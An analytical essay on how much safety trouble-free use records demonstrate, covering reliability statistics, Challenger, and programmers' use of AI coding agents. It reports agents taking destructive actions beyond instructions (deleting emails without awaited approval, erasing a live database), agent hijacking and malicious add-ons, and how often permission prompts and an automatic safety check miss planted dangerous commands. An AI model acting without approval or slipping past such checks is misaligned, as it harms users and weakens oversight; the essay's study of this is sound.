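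None of these rates transfers directly to software or AI. Drugs reach doctors only after trials that catch many of the quick and common harms, and most software has no equivalent. A drug also stays chemically the same, so ten years of use provides evidence about a single product, whereas a developer can change a program or an AI model overnight. Attackers can also make software more dangerous by studying it for weaknesses, which has no parallel in drugs. Finally, a rate for software would depend on what counted as harm. Counting security fixes would include nearly every large program, while counting permanent withdrawals would include very few.

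All of these lists leave out technologies that experts disliked and abandoned early, although expert judgment may have worked best in those cases. Suppose that 30 of 100 new tools are hazardous, and that experts reject 15 of those and 5 of the safe ones. Of the 80 tools they adopt, 15 are hazardous, or about 19%. Now suppose that in another field, 19% of new tools are hazardous and experts adopt every tool. An assessor who studies only adopted tools will find the same 19% in both fields, even though expert adoption is evidence of safety in the first field and not in the second. To tell the fields apart, she would need to know which tools the experts rejected. Drug companies have part of that record because they drop many candidates during human trials, some for safety reasons.

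## How much safety does a record of trouble-free use demonstrate?

An assessor who lacks a base rate for a new technology can still look at its own record. A company might report that its staff have run an AI agent for 30,000 sessions and that the agent has never deleted a file they wanted to keep. Widespread adoption builds up such records quickly because every user adds to the total. But a clean record is compatible with a range of failure rates, and an assessor needs to know the highest rate in that range.

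### The rule of three

Assume that every session has the same probability *p* of a failure and that sessions are independent. The chance that one session goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* sessions in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the more surprising a clean record would be. Statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which its chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

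Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, a company that has run 30,000 sessions without losing a file can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If it runs 1,000 sessions a day, it could still lose a file every ten days on average.

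"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above 1 in 10,000, a record this clean would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. The probability that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

Keyhole surgery was booming in the 1990s, and some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule and urged them to apply it to their own results. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 5%.

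A short clean record may not even show that a new product is as safe as the one it replaces. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. The new one has caused none in 167 patients, so the rule of three puts its risk below 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would have a serious reaction.

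The 1.8% is an upper limit, not a best guess. Winkler and colleagues consider a doctor who starts out expecting the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, her expected risk is only 0.022%. Much of that reassurance comes from her starting beliefs, which is a good reason to state them openly.

Using the rule-of-three ceiling as a cautious estimate can also understate a risk. The daughter of one of the three researchers was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the ceiling as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using the researchers' best estimate of that rate put it at 5.3%.

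### Failures that matter at one in a billion

Some failures are so serious that a rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too high. If a failure would matter even at a rate of one in a billion, the company needs 3 billion clean sessions, 100,000 times the 30,000 it has. At 1,000 sessions a day, that would take more than 8,000 years.

Civil aviation requires a critical aircraft system to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that nobody could demonstrate such reliability for complex software before it went into service.

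They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t₀* hours without failing. For her, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

An observer whose only evidence is 1,000 hours of trouble-free use should give the technology an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without trouble, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. To reach even odds on a billion trouble-free hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion of them, which would take about 114,000 years.

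If a technology's use doubles every year, next year's use will equal all its use so far. Under the formula, an assessor with no evidence except a clean record should therefore give only even odds that the record will stay clean for another year.

Running many copies at once helps less than one might hope. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers should expect to wait for one failure of a hypothetical flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight.

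| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would be too few to estimate the failure rate well, and they noted that testers can rarely afford to run more than ten copies of such systems.

Fixing bugs as they turn up isn't enough either. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, and finding the rest is harder and improves reliability less. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time. A developer's good reputation also adds less than people expect. If a method has produced ultra-reliable software ten times out of ten, an observer with no other evidence should still expect a 1 in 12 chance that it will fail to do so the next time. Littlewood and Strigini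 concluded that combining several kinds of evidence would help, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

Littlewood and Strigini didn't claim that extremely reliable software is impossible. American telephone switches reportedly had no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but people knew this only because so many switches had been in use. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini complained that even sympathetic readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, when the limit depends on the system and the evidence about it. By then, cheap computing had made far more simulated testing possible, although the value of the results depends on the quality of the simulation. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*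 (Ashmore, 2014) is somewhat more hopeful. It argues that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

Very widespread adoption is the only practical way to get the missing exposure. A program that 100 million people use once a day reaches 3 billion sessions in a month, more than any laboratory could run. But at that scale, a failure that occurs once in a billion sessions affects a member of the public about every ten days.

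Aircraft makers limit this problem by putting new aircraft into service in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that regulators certifying a new aircraft need to be confident in its safety only for perhaps the first six months of a small fleet's operation, rather than for the type's whole lifetime. Six months without a failure then support another six with more aircraft. Smaller steps justify more confidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, even an observer with no other evidence can be 91% confident that a step will be free of failures if it adds a tenth to all previous use, compared with 50% if it doubles that use.

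### What engineers demand before they trust a record

Suppliers sometimes ask regulators to accept a clean record as proof. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls evaluating a company's argument that its software was suitable for new American nuclear reactors because it had run for four or five decades without failing.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows this kind of argument under the name "proven in use". An engineer may put a component into a safety system without the usual assessment if the component's history is good enough. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". The user must have recorded the component's hours in use and every revision of its built-in software, and must have a formal system for collecting failure data that separates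 dangerous failures from safe ones. The user must also show that the old application is clearly comparable with the new one.

Under the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate with 95% confidence takes about three times as many failure-free hours as the claimed average time between failures. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate that a claim of less than one failure per 100,000 hours needs 300,000 failure-free hours. One machine running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate them. A claim of less than one failure per 100 million hours needs 300 million failure-free hours.

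Those hours count only if the design stays the same. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) says this condition requires an identical program file and processor chip with a long history of use, such as a year or more. Schäbe and Braband (2015) say in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that engineers should usually treat a component with a fixed bug as a different component, so even an improvement can mean that the earlier hours no longer count.

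The conditions of use must also match those in the record, and small differences can matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode that stops it from doing its normal job and is switched on by a rare combination of inputs. The supplier's records probably contain no such inputs, because ordinary customers never enter them, but a new customer's equipment might produce them now and then. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

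Engineers on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance component that had worked well on Ariane 4, and they cut back on testing because of that record. But Ariane 5 accelerated sideways much faster than Ariane 4, so on its first flight, in June 1996, a number grew too large for the software to convert. Both guidance computers shut down, and the rocket was lost. Ariane 4 eventually flew 116 times without a failure of that component, though some of those flights came after the accident. Even if all 116 had come first, under identical conditions, they would have ruled out only a failure rate above about 2.6%, by the rule of three.

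Failure reports need to be complete and detailed. In an automated car, a safety monitor can fail by braking when it shouldn't or by not braking when it should, but a log may record only that it failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that assessors who use such coarse records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be conservative.

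The Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband assume, for illustration, that it had given about 50,000 treatments without an accident by the day before the first overdose. Even if each treatment counts as an hour of operation, the total is a sixth of the 300,000 hours that IEC 61508 would require for its lowest level of safety.

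One of the machine's faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. The early record therefore came partly from operators who were too slow to trigger the fault, and patients became more likely to be exposed to it as operators grew more skilled.

Engineers disagree about how closely a system's future use must match its past use before its record can demonstrate safety. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, and they doubt that anyone could show this for something as complicated as an operating system. Schäbe and Braband think similar environments are enough, provided that failures are rare and independent and that the component's past use was typical. The looser standard is more practical for a valve controller with a few kinds of input, but it is harder to defend when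 a single unfamiliar input can cause a disaster, as one did on Ariane 5.

### Adding what is already known

The rule of three doesn't account for the quality of a design. An automated car with a simple, thoroughly checked emergency braking system needs as many failure-free miles to support the same claim about its failure rate as a car that nobody has examined. Bayesian methods can account for such evidence, but they normally require the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify such detailed assignments, and when no failures have been observed, the result depends heavily on them.

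Conservative Bayesian inference needs only part of that information. The assessor states a limited belief that she can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design target. The method then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with that belief gives the least support to the safety claim.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to the claim that an automated car is at least as safe as a human driver. American drivers in 2013 had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, and the car is designed to have a hundredth of that rate. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets this target. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the remaining 10% of the probability is all on the car being only just more dangerous than a human driver, because a larger difference would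 take fewer fatality-free miles to rule out.

She starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the miles driven without a death must multiply her odds by 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. If she had been only 10% sure at the start, her odds would have been 1 to 9, the miles would have had to multiply them by 171, and she would have needed 476 million. The classical calculation, which ignores prior evidence, requires 275 million.

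A strong starting belief therefore reduces the driving needed by about 200 million miles, but an assessor has to justify that belief by checking the design. An assessor who became 90% sure because experts were already using the car, and then added their trouble-free miles, would be counting some of the same evidence twice. The method also cannot show that the car is safer than its design target, however many miles the car drives.

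Under this method, a single death greatly increases the mileage required. For a stricter claim of about four deaths per billion miles, I calculate that the assessor would need about 190 million miles with no deaths. With one death, the assessor would need 3.9 billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues.

### Counting only the exposure that could have shown the harm

In the rule of three, *n* should be the number of sessions in which the harm could have occurred and been discovered. This number can be a small fraction of all sessions for a new, fast-growing technology.

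**Latency.** Imagine that use doubles every year for ten years. If people use the technology for 1 unit in the first year, they use it for 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 512 in the tenth, for a total of 1,023. If harm takes five years to appear, only use from the first five years is old enough to have revealed any. That is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16, or 31 units:

31 / 1,023 ≈ 3%

If use doubles every year and harm takes five years to appear, only about 1/32 of all use is old enough to have revealed it, because each doubling halves that share. The length of the history hardly affects this figure. If use had instead stayed constant over the ten years, half of it would have been old enough. The calculation assumes that all harm takes exactly five years, so if some cases appear sooner, recent use provides a little evidence too.

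A record of safe use can count for less once the technology changes. Zhao and colleagues take a car that has just completed the 69 million miles it needed, and ask how many more an updated version must drive. The new version needs no more miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the original, about 19 million if she is 99% sure, and about 170 million if she is 80% sure. The last figure is higher than the original car's because she had 90% confidence that the original met its design target, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

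Frequent updates and delayed harms together can leave no relevant record. If a developer replaces an AI model every year and a harm takes five years to appear, no session with the current model can be old enough to reveal it. Any evidence from use must then come from earlier models, and its relevance depends on how closely the current model resembles them.

A new kind of task has a similar effect. If 300 of the company's 30,000 sessions involved making payments, it has only 300 trials of whether the agent pays the right people. New attackers undermine the calculation more, as they did on the early internet, because they don't choose their inputs at random. An attacker who finds one input that works can use it every time.

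**Under-reporting.** People who lose half an hour's work to a software fault often redo it without reporting the fault. If users report only a fraction *r* of failures, the absence of reports in *n* sessions puts the failure rate below 3/(*r* × *n*) instead of 3/*n*. With one failure in ten reported, 30,000 sessions without a report put the rate below 1 in 1,000, the same limit as 3,000 sessions with full reporting. Harm to outsiders may be reported much less often, because they may not know what harmed them or whom to tell. The company could avoid guessing *r* by having someone carefully check 3,000 sessions chosen at random. Finding no failures would support the same limit of 1 in 1,000.

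Here is what these corrections do to the company's record.

| What the assessor allows for | Sessions that count | Failure rate below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One failure in ten reported | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Five-year latency, with use doubling yearly | 909 | 1 in 300 |
| Both of these | 91 | 1 in 30 |
| Only 300 sessions involved the task | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Sessions may also not be independent. If 300 people each ran the agent 100 times, and failures depend mainly on how each person's computer is set up, the 30,000 sessions amount to only about 300 independent tests.

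### Damaged seals and safe landings

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights could not rule out a loss rate of one in eight. Yet Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA managers had put the risk as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers gave him figures closer to 1 in 100.

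Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber rings sealed each joint, and the designers had assumed that the gas would never damage them. Engineers found damage after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Their tests suggested that a ring could lose more rubber than this one had and still seal the joint, so they judged the risk tolerable. Rings were damaged on later flights too, some of them more severely, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the joints had a margin of safety.

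The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. A group sees a departure from what it expected, finds a reason to accept it, and then judges the next departure against it. In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers mostly followed their procedures, and each decision seemed reasonable in light of the one before. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules and gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

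A shuttle flight that lands safely with a damaged O-ring adds to the record of safe flights, but it is also evidence that the joint does not work as designed. Feynman objected to the claim that an O-ring burned only a third of the way through had a safety factor of three. The rings were not supposed to burn at all, and nobody understood the damage well enough to predict how far it would go next time.

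The record did contain a warning about cold weather. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The commission later included the flights without damage and found that rings had been damaged on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. *Challenger* launched at about 36°F, far colder than any earlier flight.

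Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers after NASA officials challenged the recommendation. One senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the main weakness of Vaughan's account was that it attributed this exercise of power to culture.

Perrow's criticism is partly right, because not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Six months before the accident, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could kill people. But the managers' use of power on one night can't explain why competent engineers had approved flights with damaged rings for four years. Vaughan's account is better at explaining those approvals, and Perrow's at explaining why the engineers' objection failed when they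 finally made it.

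## What do expert users of AI agents do, and what do they believe?

Programmers use AI agents more than people in any other profession. A coding agent reads a project's files, writes code and runs commands on the programmer's own computer, so its mistakes can destroy work as well as waste time. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to the company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

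Surveys and usage records from 2025 and 2026 suggest that programmers only partly meet the five conditions for informative adoption, even though their enthusiasm should be good evidence that agents are safe if any group's is. They understand software, they can inspect what an agent has done, and the files at risk are often their own.

### Daily use and limited trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys its users every year. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 73% of respondents who used AI coding assistants or agents in 2026 did so every day. The survey also asked how much people trusted the output of AI tools and agents at work, and 14,304 people answered (Stack Overflow, *Developer Survey 2026*, 2026).

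| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four kinds of trust to get 87% and describes this as a huge increase from 31% in 2025, but the two figures aren't comparable. The question changed between the surveys, and the 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks. Stack Overflow also reported in 2025 that 29% of developers trusted AI tools to handle complex tasks, down from 35% the year before.

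These programmers are much less confident in AI than the number of daily users would suggest. Most use it within limits, most commonly only when they can easily check the result. That is sensible, but it protects them only from mistakes that are easy to find. A programmer can click a button to see whether it works, but she might need days to find out whether the code behind it would let a stranger read customers' records.

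The limits also show in what they use AI for. According to Stack Overflow, 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% use it to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair the live systems that customers depend on. Like the security teams that let agents rank alerts but not shut down systems, they may be keeping agents away from work where mistakes would do the most harm. But some may not work on live systems, or their employers may forbid using AI on them. The limits may be loosening. Anthropic classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026.

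Some of the most expert users have publicly asked for restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of the signers presumably use coding agents every day, which is consistent with signing. An engineer who stopped using agents would barely affect how quickly her industry automates its research, so her daily use reveals little about whether she thinks this automation is dangerous. The letter is better evidence of the signers' beliefs, though it can't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

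### What users approve

Many agents can show a permission prompt before they act, which gives the user a chance to stop a harmful command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are routine, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate can't show whether users would notice a harmful one.

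Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, gave them coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An approval is therefore very weak evidence that a command is safe. If people approve dangerous commands 86% of the time and safe ones about 97% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.89, so an approval lowers a 20% chance of danger only to about 18%. After 50 prompts the ratio is about 0.98, the same as in the earlier example of experts adopting something whose harm is delayed. These figures are rough because the two approval rates come from different groups.

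Users are much more critical of an agent's plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. This fits Anthropic's finding that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users read plans because a plan determines whether they get the software they want. A single command rarely affects that, but it can delete a database. Users seem to give most of their attention to usefulness and much less to individual commands, where the agent could do the most sudden damage.

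Many users avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Almost half of users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers from August 14, 2026. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks the risky ones, so the user sees far fewer prompts. The company therefore had a reason to look for evidence that prompts don't work. The testers may also have been careless because their own projects weren't at risk, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

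The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands. People caught about 15% of the commands that it blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 that it missed, so the two together would still have let 110 dangerous commands through. Because people were less likely to catch the commands that the check missed, adding a human reviewer would give less protection than if their errors were independent.

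Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how common such harm is in ordinary use or which mode is safer. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, for example, harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall.

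Developers appear to take more care over finished code than over commands. IT Pro's *AI might help speed up software development* reports that 81% of developers in a study by the software company Harness now spend more time reviewing code. This may be because there is more code to review, and reviewing it can't stop a command that has already run.

### What changes with experience

Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports both changes, summarising an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. The study found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

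Experts may therefore be replacing step-by-step approval with monitoring. Someone who watches an agent work and stops it when it goes wrong may well supervise it better than someone who clicks "yes" fifty times. But interrupting helps only if the user sees the problem before the damage is done. She has plenty of time to stop an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but she may have only seconds to stop one that is deleting a database.

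Experts also let agents do more between checks. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, a typical instruction from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Experts' sessions were about twice as likely as novices' to end in verified success, such as code that passed its tests.

In that study, an "expert" is someone whom an AI model judged, from reading the transcript, to know the task well. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she can say exactly what rules a script must follow and spots the case it gets wrong. That is a reasonable definition of a sophisticated user, but it doesn't measure whether she knows what an agent might do to her files or whether a web page could hijack it.

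*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes what happened when the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the agent couldn't tell which parts of the site were live, and it erased the live site along with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He wrote afterwards that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion, but he still thinks AI assistants save a lot of time.

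### Use that managers count

Many programmers are not entirely free to refuse to use AI. Adaptavist, a technology company, surveyed 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. In *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, Sugue (2026) reports that 52% used AI more often than they needed to because their organisation expected it. Of those surveyed, 47% said that managers judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 37% feared losing their jobs if they did not use it.

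The 52% figure doesn't quite support the opening claim of Sugue's article that half of developers use AI mainly to show management that they are adopting it. A programmer who uses an agent for four hours because it helps her, and for a fifth hour because her manager is tracking her use, belongs in the 52% even though the pressure explains only one of those five hours and not why she adopted the agent.

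Forty-one percent of survey respondents would remove AI agents from the workforce entirely if they could. Some of them may use agents every day, like the parcel companies in the earlier example that each install a sorting machine they would rather nobody had. Their objection need not be about safety. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’*, says that respondents to the same survey complained of fewer chances to learn by doing, a squeeze on mid-career jobs, and the extra work of checking what AI produces.

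A second survey gives similar evidence. IT Brew's *Developers fear performance evaluations based on AI data* reports that 54% of developers in a Harness survey of 700 developers and managers feared evaluations linked to their use of AI. Both Harness and Adaptavist sell products or services to software teams, so they gain from publicity about the difficulties of adopting AI. Neither survey measured how many developers would stop using AI if nobody monitored their use.

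Some large employers track how much their engineers use AI. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, quotes a manager at Meta who said that each engineer's use of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, had become a data point in performance reviews. High use isn't automatically good there, but an engineer who seems to achieve little and also uses little AI now looks especially bad. Uber found that "power users", who worked with agents on at least 20 days a month, submitted 52% more code changes than engineers who used AI less. Orosz points out that Uber's account included nothing about the quality of the changes.

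Suppose that 40% of programmers are under pressure to use an agent and would do so whatever they thought of its safety. The rest would use it with probability 0.6 if it had a serious hazard and 0.9 if it did not. If the chance of a serious hazard is initially put at 20%, seeing one programmer use the agent lowers it to about 17%. It would fall to about 14% if every programmer were free to refuse. Adoption is still evidence of safety under this much pressure, but it is weaker evidence.

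### Shared defaults and popular threads

The number of independent judgments behind agent use is probably far smaller than the number of users. In Stack Overflow's survey, 66% of people who used coding agents used Claude Code and 59% used GitHub Copilot, so many of them rely on the same two products. Default settings reduce the number of independent judgments further. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, most new sessions on the affected plans began to run in it because of one company's decision. Users previously had to choose auto mode, but now only those who turn it off reveal much about their own judgment.

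People also learn about agents from each other online. In *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied when these discussions turn to evidence. They collected 865 threads from two Reddit communities between January 1 and February 6, 2026. One community was about OpenClaw, an AI agent that was spreading rapidly, and the other was about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They searched the comments for web links and words such as "source" and "proof".

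In the Moltbook community, the most popular quarter of threads took a median of 4.2 hours to get their first verification comment, if they got one at all, compared with about 20 minutes for the rest. Early readers of popular threads would therefore often have found enthusiasm without evidence. Popular threads were still more likely to get a verification comment eventually, although the paper's abstract describes verification in them as delayed or entirely absent. In the Moltbook community, 33% of popular threads had at least one, compared with 16% of the rest, and in the OpenClaw community 54% did, compared with 35%.

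These results are only modest evidence that popularity discourages checking. A thread counted as popular with a score of only six in one community and three in the other. Unpopular threads also tend to stop getting comments quickly, so any request for evidence in them has to come early. In the OpenClaw community, the median delay rounded to zero hours for both groups, which suggests that automatic comments containing links may have produced many of the matches. Shi and DiFranzo present the analysis as descriptive and don't claim that popularity caused the delay.

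### How well programmers judge their own speed

Programmers should find it easier to judge whether an agent saves them time than whether it is safe, because they experience its speed every day. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether programmers could tell if AI saved them time. It had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

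They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI than without it.

The speed result is mainly of historical interest, although articles such as kt.team's *Simple is not easy* still cite it. The participants used tools from early 2025, and agents can now complete work that would take a person hours. METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but the range of uncertainty around each estimate included a small slowdown.

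METR didn't trust those figures, because programmers had become so reluctant to work without AI that it was hard to make a fair comparison. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. The missing tasks were probably ones where AI helped most, so METR thought the true benefit was likely larger and decided to redesign the experiment.

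The gap between belief and measurement in the first trial is more relevant to safety than the slowdown. Skilled programmers judging familiar work got even the direction of the effect wrong. It isn't clear whether programmers still misjudge their speed by as much. In Atlassian's annual survey, the share of developers who said that AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, even though the tools improved, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Developers may have started to count the time they spend correcting AI output, or they may have forgotten how long the work used to take. Either way, estimates that change this much are a poor measure of what agents do for them.

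A programmer can't easily judge whether an AI agent makes her faster, because she never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI. But she is likely to notice if the agent deletes a folder. Her continued use of the agent is therefore better evidence that it rarely deletes her files than that it makes her faster. It is much weaker evidence that the agent's code is free of security flaws, since she may never notice them.

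Such flaws may already be common. Nolan cites the security company Apiiro, which found that developers using AI introduced about ten times as many security issues as others did, and the code-review company CodeRabbit, which found about 1.7 times as many issues of all kinds in AI-written code as in human-written code. Both companies sell products that find such problems. If flaws in AI-written code last as long as those in the earlier study of open-source projects, about four years on average, then by December 2026 developers would have found only about a fifth of the flaws that agents introduced that January. AI tools that search for flaws may shorten the delay.

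### OpenClaw

OpenClaw shows how widely people can adopt an agent before there is much evidence about its safety. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version, under another name, in November 2025. The agent runs on a user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps, and can read email, browse the web and run commands. By the end of January 2026, more than 100,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than deciding to use it, but many people did install OpenClaw.

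Security problems emerged within weeks. Researchers found a flaw that let an attacker take over a user's agent if the user clicked a malicious link. The internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 21,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the public internet. Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public collection and found that 341 were malicious, most designed to steal passwords and other data.

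Security researchers discovered these problems by looking for them. An ordinary user whose agent answered her email correctly had no reason to suspect that one of its add-ons was copying her passwords. On January 20, thousands of satisfied users like her could have told an assessor that OpenClaw was useful, but almost nothing about whether it was secure.

Some people used agents even though they knew the hazard. Summer Yue worked at Meta on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox she could delete and to wait for her approval. The agent started deleting emails without asking, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the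 conversation, and it lost her instruction to wait.

Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher made Pi, the core software in OpenClaw that connects an AI model to its tools. They later became prominent critics of how people use agents. Interviewed by Mims (2026) for *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*, the two programmers warned that companies were producing large amounts of buggy and sometimes dangerous code by letting AI build systems that nobody had properly designed or tested. Zechner thought companies could continue like this for months or perhaps years before they faced the consequences.

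Both men still use AI for drudgery in their own projects, but their warning is about other uses. Counting them only as adopters would miss the more informative half of their opinion. Their warning isn't decisive either. Rohan Varma, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, told Mims that engineers can use the agent to test code and look for security problems, although people remain responsible for reviewing the code in critical systems.

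### Who cleans up

Agents' mistakes often burden someone other than the person who ran the agent. Shortly before Mims's interview, Zechner banned a programmer from one of his projects because the man's agent kept filing bogus bug reports. The man didn't know about the reports, and he had no reason to stop using his agent, since Zechner was the one who had to read them.

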